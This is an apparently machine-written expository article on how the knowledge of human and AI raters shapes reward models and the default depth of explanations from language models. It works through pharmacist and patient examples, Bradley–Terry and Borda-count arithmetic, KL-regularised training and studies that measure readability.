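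Raters also gave different reasons when they had the details. They cited clarity, style or length less often and relevance, correctness or completeness more often, a shift of 5 to 7 points for both people and AI judges. An AI model sorted these reasons into categories that fit explanations poorly. It counted "length" as superficial and "level of detail" as content, but a rater who finds an answer about penicillin too long may mean that it tells the patient things he already knows.

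Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the raters chose well for the asker. An AI model had picked the answers to the follow-up questions, so there was no real person who could confirm or contradict the raters' choices.

### Imagining a reader

A developer who knows nothing about the reader can still ask raters to put themselves in the reader's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), 336 online workers were told about experiments on perspective-taking, and 68 per cent predicted that people who tried to adopt another person's perspective would judge that person more accurately.

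In the first 15 of the 25 experiments, participants judged strangers. They identified emotions from faces and postures, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or decided whether somebody on video was lying. Participants told to imagine being the other person reported trying harder to take that person's perspective than those given no instructions, but they were less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.26, confidence interval −0.40 to −0.12). Accuracy didn't fall consistently across the individual experiments, so it is safer to conclude that the instructions didn't help. They also didn't reliably help in later experiments, in which people predicted the preferences of friends, partners or spouses. The instructions occasionally made people more confident.

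The instructions did make people rely less on their own point of view. Eyal and colleagues measured this reliance with a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is out, her sister moves it to a red one. Participants, who knew about the move, estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. The higher their estimate for the red container, the more they were attributing their own knowledge to her.

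Reducing this bias doesn't always improve a judgement. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed their spouse shared their own. A pharmacist who rates answers for other pharmacists is in much the same position, since her own preference may be the best evidence she has of theirs.

In Camerer and colleagues' formula for the curse of knowledge, *w* is the weight that the pharmacist gives to her own knowledge. Telling her to imagine the patient may lower *w*, so that she relies more on her estimate of what he will make of the text. In the formula, that estimate is always correct. But if she wrongly imagines that he has never heard of bacteria, she will choose an explanation that is too basic for him. Wittwer and colleagues' results suggest that this mistake could be as bad for him as overestimating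 what he knows.

There are two good reasons not to apply these experiments directly to raters. The first is that Eyal and colleagues deliberately chose tests where two people's views were not known to differ in one direction. When there is such a known difference, they point out, relying less on one's own view automatically improves accuracy. A pharmacist almost certainly knows more about penicillin than her patient does, so imagining his view should at least move her judgement in the right direction, though it might go too far.

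The other reason is that raters can receive a description of the reader, whereas the participants who looked at photographs learned nothing new from trying to imagine the person. The story about Vicki resembles a good description because it specifies what she has seen and missed. If the pharmacist learns that the patient knows what a cell is but has never heard of a cell wall, she can work out that the short answer will fail, but she learns much less from "high school education."

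Eyal and colleagues' final experiment supports this distinction. Talking to the other person made people's predictions of that person's views more accurate, but imagining that person's perspective did not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review, also recommends getting another person's perspective directly as the most widely effective method, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell whether the method they are using is effective. A developer therefore can't count on raters to report when they are only guessing.

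### When readers rate for themselves

If judging for somebody else is so hard, the intended readers could rate the explanations themselves, which would remove the mismatch between raters and readers. They might still not prefer the explanation they understand best, because people can think they have understood something when they haven't.

*Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* reports a study in which 514 online workers read lay summaries of ChatGPT's answers in nine clinical scenarios. At least 89.5 per cent of them rated each summary as clear. But only 324 workers, or 63.0 per cent, correctly understood one of the summaries, compared with 87.4 per cent for another. At least 460 people had called the first summary clear, so at least 136 of them did so without understanding it correctly. A developer who looked only at the clarity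 ratings would have seen little reason to revise it. Harder comprehension questions may explain some of the low score, but they can't explain why so few readers found the summary unclear.

Ratings can also miss differences in how well readers understand two kinds of text. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025) evaluated plain-language health summaries with a large group of online participants. According to a later paper, *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), the participants rated summaries by people and by language models similarly but understood the human-written ones better. Training a reward model on these readers' preferences would have done little to make it score the better-understood summaries higher.

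Chan and colleagues' own study at first seems to support the opposite. Fifty laypeople each read six summaries of medical research. Experts had written the first three. For the other three, participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary suited to those questions. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions selected by medical annotators and rated the text on nine five-point scales.

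| | Expert-written | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Average comprehension score | 9.03 | 9.83 |
| Rating for explaining unfamiliar concepts | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| Rating for simplicity | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Rating for matching the reader's knowledge | 4.13 | 4.42 |
| Rating for informativeness | 4.21 | 4.38 |

Participants understood more with the personalised summaries and rated them higher on all nine scales. A developer who chose between the two kinds of summary by their ratings would have picked the one that readers understood better. However, individual participants' ratings were practically unrelated to their comprehension scores, with no correlation stronger than 0.08 in either direction.

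This result is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. A study of 50 people could easily miss a true correlation of around 0.3, and many participants got perfect scores on the personalised summaries, which left little variation to correlate with ratings. The reported *p*-values also suggest that the correlations compare participants with one another, and some people give higher marks than others. Participants who trusted health websites more, for example, tended to rate both kinds of summary higher without understanding them better, though this pattern didn't survive correction for multiple comparisons. Generous marking matters less in preference data, because each rater compares two answers. A test closer to preference data would give each person two summaries and check whether they better understood the one they preferred.

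The improvement in comprehension may not be due to personalisation either. The two kinds of summary also differed in length and style, and participants always read the expert-written summaries first and discussed the research with the chatbot before reading the personalised one. Comprehension rose for 27 participants and fell for 13. Most of the falls were small, but in some of the five larger ones the conversation had led to speculation or away from the main findings. A summary that responds closely to a reader's questions can still leave a wrong impression of the research.

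*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) also found that liking and understanding rose together. The study used GPT-4 to summarise 15 US Supreme Court decisions at the reading level of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old. Participants read either one of these summaries or one by a legal expert. Those who read the simpler version answered basic factual questions about the case more accurately, rated the text higher and were more willing to share it. People with less formal education preferred the simpler version more strongly. Someone with legal training had already checked that the summaries were faithful to the decisions, so participants didn't have to assess accuracy and could rate only what they were well placed to judge.

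The results may be mixed because the difference between the texts was more obvious in some studies than in others. A reader who gets lost in a lawyer's summary knows it, so the difficulty lowers both his rating and his test score. If two texts both read smoothly, he may not notice that one has left out a step or misled him, and then his rating can't reflect it. This would explain why ratings favoured the more comprehensible summaries of court decisions but not the human-written health summaries, which were compared with fluent texts by language models. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. But preference data usually come from pairs of fluent answers, so a patient who compares two pleasant explanations of penicillin may be no better than the pharmacist at choosing the one that would teach him why his own cells survive.

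## How a reward model turns raters' knowledge into one preferred depth

Preference data don't show whether a pharmacist or a patient compared the two explanations of penicillin. The reward model therefore has to combine the choices of people with very different knowledge into one score for each explanation, and we can work out roughly what that score will be.

### Where the rater's knowledge drops out

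Let *u*(*x*, *y*, *k*) be the utility of explanation *y* as an answer to question *x* for a rater with knowledge *k*. This is the earlier *U*(*e*, *k*) with the question included. The value of *k* can be as crude as "pharmacist" or "patient". Only differences in utility matter, because adding the same amount to the utilities of two answers doesn't change the rater's choice between them.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such a difference into a probability. A rater with knowledge *k* who compares *y* with *y*′ chooses *y* with probability

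P(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*, *k*) = σ(*u*(*x*, *y*, *k*) − *u*(*x*, *y*′, *k*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)).

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two explanations are equally useful to the rater, she chooses each half the time. If one is more useful by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is more useful by 2, 88 per cent.

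A standard reward model uses the same formula with a score *r*(*x*, *y*) in place of the utility:

P(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. There is no *k* in *r*(*x*, *y*), but the choices still depend on it. If *p*(*k*) is the share of the pool with knowledge *k*, a rater drawn at random chooses *y* with probability

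Σₖ *p*(*k*) · σ(*u*(*x*, *y*, *k*) − *u*(*x*, *y*′, *k*)).

The reward model has to match this average with a single difference in score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that an average of sigmoids is not the sigmoid of an average, and that the gap between them grows as people's preferences vary more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices but who may not resemble anyone in the pool.

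All this assumes that each rater has a definite utility for each explanation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no stable preference, and that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Raters who guess would pull the pool's choices towards an even split, which shrinks the difference in score but can't reverse it. Inconsistent choices that are biased in one direction could reverse it, and Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in two preference datasets.

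### Pharmacists rate, patients read

Let *F* be the full explanation of penicillin and *S* the short one. Suppose *F* is better than *S* by 2 for a patient and worse by 1 for a pharmacist. Patients then choose *F* with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and pharmacists with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. These numbers are invented and set far apart to make the effect easy to see. The experts and crowd workers Jha compared differed much less on average.

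If 80 per cent of the raters are pharmacists, the share of choices that go to *F* is

0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.391.

With only one pair of answers to fit, the reward model can match this share exactly. It needs σ(*r*(*x*, *F*) − *r*(*x*, *S*)) = 0.391, so

*r*(*x*, *F*) − *r*(*x*, *S*) = ln(0.391 / 0.609) ≈ −0.44.

The short explanation gets the higher score. But if 80 per cent of the readers are patients, the average difference in utility across all readers is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = +1.4 in favour of *F*, so the model has learned the wrong order for them. If the readers had done the rating, they would have chosen *F* 75.8 per cent of the time, and the fitted difference would have been about +1.14.

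The calculation assumes that a reader benefits from an explanation exactly as much as a rater with the same knowledge would value it. This assumption fails for patients who find an explanation clear without understanding it, as many readers of the prostate cancer summaries did. For them, even the +1.14 may not favour the explanation that teaches them more.

### Why the learned order flips early

The pool in this example prefers *S* on average too, by 0.4, so the order is wrong because the pool contains the wrong people. But a reward model can also misrepresent the average utility of its own pool. The table varies the share of pharmacists and keeps everything else the same.

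| Pharmacists in the pool | Choices that go to *F* | Fitted difference in score | Pool's mean difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.8% | +1.14 | +1.40 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 60% | 51.4% | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 65% | 48.3% | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| 70% | 45.2% | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| 80% | 39.1% | −0.44 | −0.40 |

The reward model's ranking reverses when pharmacists make up about 62 per cent of the rater pool, but the mean utility changes sign only at two thirds. Between those two shares, *F* is better for the raters on average but still gets the lower score.

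This happens because the sigmoid flattens out, so once a patient already chooses *F* nearly nine times in ten, needing it even more barely raises that rate. A patient's preference is twice as strong as a pharmacist's, so two pharmacists balance one patient in utility. In choices, about 1.65 pharmacists are enough, because the patient's preference raises the chance of choosing *F* to 0.381 above one half, while a pharmacist's lowers it to 0.231 below.

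The point at which the order flips depends on how random the raters' choices are. If every rater always picked the explanation that was better for them, the strength of their preferences would have no effect and the order would flip at 50 per cent. If choices were very noisy, the sigmoid would be almost straight over the relevant range and the order would flip at close to two thirds.

One may doubt that strength of preference should count at all. A developer who thinks the majority should decide would accept *S* from a pool with 65 per cent pharmacists, even though the pharmacists lose less from *F* than the patients lose from *S*. The band between 62 and 67 per cent is also narrow. In this example, the composition of the pool matters far more than the bend in the curve, because a reward model that recovered the pool's mean utility perfectly would still prefer *S* when 80 per cent of the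 raters are pharmacists.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two explanations, each score depends on comparisons with several others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's knowledge *k* is a clear case. They prove that the learned scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a term taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the set.

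The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of every pair coming up, and a reward model that is free to give each answer any score. A small penalty on large scores guarantees a unique solution. The theorem covers the pharmacists and patients above, who are Bradley–Terry raters. It assumes that raters always choose the answer with the higher utility at that moment, but Siththaranjan and colleagues count momentary noise as part of the hidden context, and noise with a suitable distribution produces the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. With two answers, the Borda count favours whichever gets more than half the choices.

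Real reward models don't meet the condition that each answer's score can be set independently, because the same parameters score every answer to every question. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when a reward model has to calculate its scores from fixed features of the text. In some cases every rater prefers one answer but the fitted scores rank the other higher, because fitting that pair worse lets the model fit other pairs better. The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference in this way. It is therefore a guide to the direction in which a mixed pool of raters pushes the scores, but an actual model may deviate from it.

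Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order does match the pool's average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently for each. Differences in knowledge don't meet this condition. In the pool with 80 per cent pharmacists, the patients' preference for *F* is 2.4 above the average and the pharmacists' is 0.6 below it. If the variation were independent and of the same kind in both answers, preferences would be spread symmetrically around the average.

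A case from their proofs shows that the learned order can be wrong even when a majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Sixty per cent of raters value answer *a* at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value answer *b* at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values answer *c* at 2. The average utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. Yet *b* comes first in the learned order, because it beats *c* in 90 per cent of comparisons and *a* in 40 per cent, an average of 65 per cent, while *a* wins 60 per cent against each. An explanation that is extremely valuable to most readers can therefore lose to one that everyone finds passable.

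The passable answer may even suit hardly anyone. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of equal size who compare summaries. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
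| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium length has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, because it wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each alternative. If the options differed in depth instead of length, a pool of beginners and specialists could teach a model to explain at a level that is too hard for the beginners and too slow for the specialists.

The order also depends on which explanations the developer compares. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average and narrowly beats the first when raters compare them directly, but the first does better against the third than the second does. If the third makes up 2 per cent of the answers offered for comparison and the other two are equally common, the second gets the top score. At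 4 per cent, the first does. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and even unlimited data would not remove the effect.

To test whether this is rare, the researchers estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda order in 20 per cent of them. Survey options aren't explanations, but the same problem can easily arise with answers written by language models. Halpern and colleagues observe that a model tends to produce many near-copies of the same answer, with different wording or length, and that adding near-copies can change the scores of the other answers. If the model being trained already favours one-line explanations, most comparisons will be against one-liners, so an explanation's score will depend heavily on how it fares against them.

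### From a difference in score to a single answer

The next stage of training can turn a difference as mild as −0.44 into near-certainty, even though four in ten choices in the pharmacists' pool went to *F*.

In that stage, the developer adjusts the language model's *policy*, π(*y* | *x*), which is the probability that it answers question *x* with *y*. The usual aim is to make

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

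as large as possible. The second term penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, its policy before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the distance moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two policies diverge. The coefficient β sets its price. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, write the coefficient as 1/β, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

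The policy that maximises this expression has a known form. The probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β). With two answers, this gives

new odds of *F* = old odds of *F* × exp((*r*(*x*, *F*) − *r*(*x*, *S*)) / β).

Suppose the model begins by giving each explanation half the time, and β is 0.1. The odds of *F* fall from 1 to exp(−4.42), or about 0.012, so *F* makes up about 1.2 per cent of the answers. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is only about 0.06, while the shift away from *F* raises the average reward by about 0.22.

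When 80 per cent of readers are patients, this training is worse for readers than no training. Before training, they get *F* half the time, which is worth 0.7 more on average than always getting *S*. After training, that advantage is about 0.02.

The result depends on the size of the difference in score relative to β. With β at 1 and the same even start, *F* would make up 39.1 per cent of answers, the same as its share of the raters' choices. With no penalty, it would disappear. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about opinions, arguing that a model that only maximises reward gives the majority's answer every time. It proposes a different penalty, under which the model's answers would be as varied as the raters' preferences. That would reduce the pharmacists' influence, but six answers in ten would still be the short one, even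 though the full one serves eight in ten readers better.

By the same arithmetic, the preferred depth can switch sharply as the mix of raters changes. At β = 0.1 and from an even start, a model trained on a pool with 50 per cent pharmacists gives *F* 95 per cent of the time. With 65 per cent pharmacists, it gives *F* 34 per cent of the time, and with 80 per cent, only 1.2 per cent of the time. A fairly modest change in hiring can therefore replace one standard explanation with the other. In the example with three lengths of summary, the medium length leads by so little that the model would give it only 36 per cent of the time, but a score equal to average utility would have cut that to 2 per cent.

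The switch is even sharper when developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before they fit the reward model, as Halpern and colleagues note that many do. If three raters from the pharmacists' pool judge each comparison, *F* wins the vote 34 per cent of the time instead of 39. The difference in score grows from −0.44 to −0.67, and *F* drops to about 0.13 per cent of the trained model's answers.

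These idealised figures assume that only two answers exist, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the model can change its answer to this question without changing any other. Real training may stop well short of the optimum. The figures also depend on the starting point. A model that gave *F* 95 per cent of the time before training would still give it 19 per cent of the time afterwards. These details affect the size of the change but not its direction, as long as training follows the scores.

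### When the readers lose nothing

Giving raters the same mix of knowledge as readers fixes the problem of the wrong pool, but the method of combining their choices must also favour whatever the developer wants to maximise, such as average utility. When 80 per cent of both groups are patients, the model learns to prefer *F*, which has the higher average utility. When 65 per cent of both groups are pharmacists, it learns to prefer *S*, although *F* still has a slightly higher average utility.

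In a more realistic setting, Shirali and colleagues tested how much the method of combining raters' choices matters. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on real pairs of chatbot replies, with simulated raters choosing between them. A third of the raters liked long texts, a third short ones and a third medium ones. When each choice came from one anonymous rater, the reward model agreed with the average utility on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. When the researchers used only choices on which all three types had agreed, agreement rose to 93.9 per cent. This test included no mismatch between raters and readers, but the small gain fits the table above, where most of the error comes from who is in the pool.

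Even a perfect average leaves some readers badly served. If patients make up 80 per cent of readers and everyone gets *F*, the average gain over *S* is 1.4. If each reader got the explanation that suited them, it would be 1.6. The 0.2 is lost because everyone gets the same depth, and the whole loss falls on the pharmacists.

A reward model can avoid that problem if the question indicates how much the reader knows. "I left school at sixteen. How does penicillin work?" and "Which enzymes does penicillin inhibit?" are different values of *x*, so *r*(*x*, *y*) can favour *F* for one and *S* for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues came across this effect by accident while studying a dataset in which raters had judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They wanted to hide the criterion from the reward model, but the two kinds of prompt were so different that the model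 could infer the criterion from the prompt. They therefore had an AI model relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion.

Raters must also act on what they can learn about the asker from the question. If the pharmacists see that the asker left school at sixteen and still choose by what they themselves find useful, the reward model will learn to prefer *S* for that question too. Judging for someone else is hard, as the previous section showed, so raters may fail to do this. They can also learn very little from a bare "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" A later section discusses another remedy, which is to give the reward model a description of the reader as a separate input.

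### Why more labels from the same pool do not help

A developer who suspects that the scores are wrong can't fix them by buying more comparisons from the same pool, because the pharmacists share a preference that doesn't average out. With five choices, *F* wins a majority by chance about 30 per cent of the time, but with 101 choices it does so only about 1 per cent of the time. The additional labels make the model more likely to learn the wrong order for the patients.

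Raters' anonymous choices don't even reveal the pool's average utility. Suppose that 48.3 per cent of choices go to *F*. They could come from a pool that is 65 per cent pharmacists, where *F* is better by 0.05 when averaged over all raters. They could also come from a pool of identical raters who all find *F* worse by 0.07. Even unlimited anonymous choices between the two explanations would look the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utility from such data when raters always pick the answer that is better for them. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to raters whose choices are partly random.

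Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and raters choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. If each rater makes a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility, however many raters take part. The proof uses a small minority who gain a great deal from one particular answer and a large majority who gain slightly from all the others. With the right group sizes, raters split evenly on every comparison, so no method can identify the valuable answer. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

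Collecting several comparisons from each rater, or timing their choices, can help with this problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many times the same person must repeat a comparison before average utility can be recovered. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about raters' preferences, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater in a pool. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. Response times would be hard to interpret for explanations, because longer texts take more time to read and beginners read technical ones slowly.

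All three approaches aim for the raters' average utility. For the pool with 80 per cent pharmacists, even an approach that worked perfectly would only change the difference from −0.44 to −0.40, and the model would still learn to give patients the short explanation. To get the readers' +1.4, the developer needs to know which choices came from patients and what share of the readers are patients. The pool already contains enough patients to estimate their preference, if someone recorded which raters were patients.

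## What depth trained models choose by default

When raters differ in what they know and the question doesn't indicate who is asking, a reward model should push a language model towards one depth of explanation. Outsiders can't calculate that depth for any real model because companies publish so little about their raters. The best direct evidence is how models answer such questions. Researchers have measured these answers in several ways, with different results.

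### Measuring depth

Here are two answers to "Why does ice float?"

> Ice floats because it is less dense than water.

> When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open pattern that takes up more room. A block of ice therefore weighs less than the same volume of liquid water. Anything that weighs less than an equal volume of water floats.

The short answer has 9 words and the long one has 40. Length is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably show depth, because extra words can be steps in the explanation or padding. The misled computer experts in Wittwer and colleagues' study changed the depth of their answers without changing the length.

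Vocabulary measures count the words that don't appear on a list of common ones. Joshi and colleagues used a list of 2,000 words, and *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) used one of 3,000. Such a count penalises the long answer for using "molecules", though a reader who knows only that water consists of tiny pieces could still follow the answer. It also misses everyday words with a technical meaning, such as "work" in physics.

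Readability formulas add sentence length. The Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher means easier, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

The short answer about ice scores 94 (fifth grade in a US school) and the long one scores 75 (seventh grade), so the answer that leaves out why ice is less dense counts as easier. Scores for such short texts are unreliable, but the formula doesn't account for missing steps in longer texts either.

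Counting explicit steps would come closer to measuring what a beginner needs, but someone has to decide what counts as a step. Panigrahi and August had an AI model split each answer into separate facts and counted those. Padding can raise that count just as extra steps can, and the count doesn't show whether one fact leads to the next. A person or an AI model could instead judge how well an answer suits a particular reader, but they would again face the difficulties of judging for someone else.

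*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Six formulas had correlations below 0.3 with the ratings, including Flesch Reading Ease at 0.29 and Linsear Write at close to zero. The Dale–Chall score, which combines sentence length with a list of familiar words, did best of the eight at 0.37. Five language models that rated the summaries did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

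Two examples show how readability formulas can misjudge difficulty. One summary mentioned acute respiratory distress syndrome and explained that it was a very serious lung disease. Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but six of the formulas placed it at college level or higher. One formula placed a medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid at tenth-grade level, apparently because the abstract was full of short abbreviations like "GCDC".

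The test was small, covered only summaries of science, and averaged the ratings that different readers gave each summary. August and colleagues, who had collected these ratings, found that ease of reading depended on how familiar the reader was with the topic, so even a formula that predicted the average perfectly would not show which readers an answer suits.

### Short answers in difficult words

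Joshi and colleagues used measures like these on four models' answers to the 13,392 "why" questions in ELI-Why. Each model answered every question once for each of three education levels and once with no reader specified, which is the default. The table gives averages. Reading time is in effect a measure of length.

| Model and measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
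| GPT-4, reading time (seconds) | 6.4 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4, Flesch score | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reading time | 4.6 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Flesch score | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reading time | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, Flesch score | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, reading time | 7.4 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
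| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, Flesch score | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

GPT-4's default answers resembled its high-school answers on only some measures, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that default answers resemble the high-school versions on every measure. In both, about half the words were outside the list of common ones, and the sentences were about the same length. But the default answers were closer in length to the elementary versions, and their Linsear Write score (13.16) was almost the same as the graduate one (13.21). For the other three models, the default Flesch scores were close to the graduate ones or lower.

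In all four models, the default answer was shorter than the high-school answer and harder to read by Flesch score. These measures can't show whether the default answer skipped steps or included every step in compact, technical language.

The answers for different levels of education also overlapped, which Joshi and colleagues call *interpretation collapse*. Flesch scores from 50 to 60 correspond to the last three years of high school, and scores from 30 to 50 to college. GPT-4's answers for people who had left school after elementary school averaged a high-school level, while its high-school and graduate answers both averaged a college level. All the DeepSeek averages were also at a college level.

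The bands are so wide that they make the overlap look larger than it is. GPT-4's answers got reliably harder from one level to the next (*p* < 0.001), but the college band spans 20 points. On the Linsear Write scale, the top band starts at grade 11 and has no upper limit, so it contains every average in the study. The Flesch score was moderately associated with the education level that raters thought an answer suited (0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1). This adds little support, because the raters also relied mostly on vocabulary and sentence structure.

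### Which readers the defaults suit

Malaviya and colleagues asked more directly who would find a default answer useful. They selected questions whose right answer depends on the asker's expertise, such as "What is distillation in machine learning?", and had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 of them without giving it further details. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 5 for readers from complete beginners to experts. The answers suited readers with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts, and the language lacked technical depth.

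Only the AI judge, Gemini, rated fit to the reader's expertise. Malaviya and colleagues collected human ratings for 75 questions, but these covered only the reader's age, economic situation and cultural background. The human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic situation. Because agreement varied this much, we can't assume that people would have agreed with Gemini about expertise.

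An answer that suits people with a basic understanding may score at college level on a readability formula. An expert would learn nothing new from the nine words about ice, and wording the reason as "owing to its comparatively inferior density" would not make the answer deeper. Long words worsen the readability score without adding any physics. A default answer can therefore be too shallow for a specialist and too hard for a beginner.

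Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared models' summaries of scientific papers with more than 35,000 short notes, mostly a single sentence, that researchers had written in their bibliographies to describe the papers they cited. Five open-weight models summarised the same papers from their abstracts, and every model's summaries scored as harder to read than the researchers' notes on all seven readability formulas. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a text requires, the notes averaged grade 15, the abstracts 16 and the models' summaries between 18 and 24.

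Lyu and Ke gave each model five sample notes and a target length, so these were not quite default answers. Sentence length may also explain much of the gap, because each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 to a Flesch–Kincaid grade. OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 38 words per sentence, against 22 in the researchers' notes, which would account for about six of the 8.5 grades between them. For Qwen3, sentence length would explain only about one grade out of nearly eight. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely heavily on specialist terms, whereas researchers think of readers outside their field. The models also reused more of the abstract's wording: 33 to 40 per cent of the words in their notes did not appear in the abstract, compared with about 46 per cent for the researchers.

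Models' answers don't always score at such a high reading level on readability formulas. In *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026), ChatGPT's answers to questions about pregnancy and motherhood scored as suitable for middle-school readers, and as easier to read than Perplexity's and Gemini's. The default level seems to depend a good deal on the topic. Even within ELI-Why, the Flesch scores of GPT-4's default answers had a standard deviation of about 16 points, not much less than the 19-point gap between its average elementary and graduate answers.

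Panigrahi and August had 16 people, most with a background in science or technology, ask GPT-5 mini about scientific topics they knew little about. Thirteen found that the ordinary chat answers varied in complexity, sometimes containing too much information or jargon and sometimes too little. Seven eventually told the model which level they wanted.

In a separate test, Panigrahi and August had GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer 98 scientific questions, writing five versions of each answer for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The answers got longer at every step up in expertise for 77 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, but the share of uncommon words rose at every step for only 5 to 46 per cent. If that share were equally likely to rise or fall at each of the four steps, it would rise at all of them for about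 6 per cent of the questions, so some models controlled vocabulary much better than chance and GPT-5.1 did not. It is apparently easier for models to add text for an expert than to choose different words.

This test concerned tailored answers. There seems to be no clear published measurement of how deep explanations from models released in 2026 are by default, so the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not apply to current models.

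### Other causes of a default

Suppose a model usually gives the nine-word answer about ice. It could have learned this from physicists who rated explanations by their own needs, but several things unrelated to raters' knowledge could also have caused it.

The model may have picked up the habit before anyone rated its answers, from the text on which developers first trained it. Joshi and colleagues found a hint of this. When raters judged that an answer written for high-school or graduate readers suited people with an elementary education, the question tended to be more similar to those on the Explain Like I'm Five forum than other questions were (*p* < 0.05). The model may have learned that such questions usually get simple answers. But the forum may also attract questions that are hard to answer at graduate level.

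Before collecting ratings, developers usually train the model on demonstrations, which are sample answers for it to imitate. A physicist who writes demonstrations may leave out the same steps whose absence she would overlook as a rater. The curse of knowledge could therefore shape the model even without ratings.

Written guidelines can influence both demonstrations and ratings. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers default style among many other things. If a company's guidelines ask for brief answers, a school-leaver who follows them may choose the nine-word answer about ice even though he would rather have read the other one. The preference data would then look as if a physicist had made the choice.

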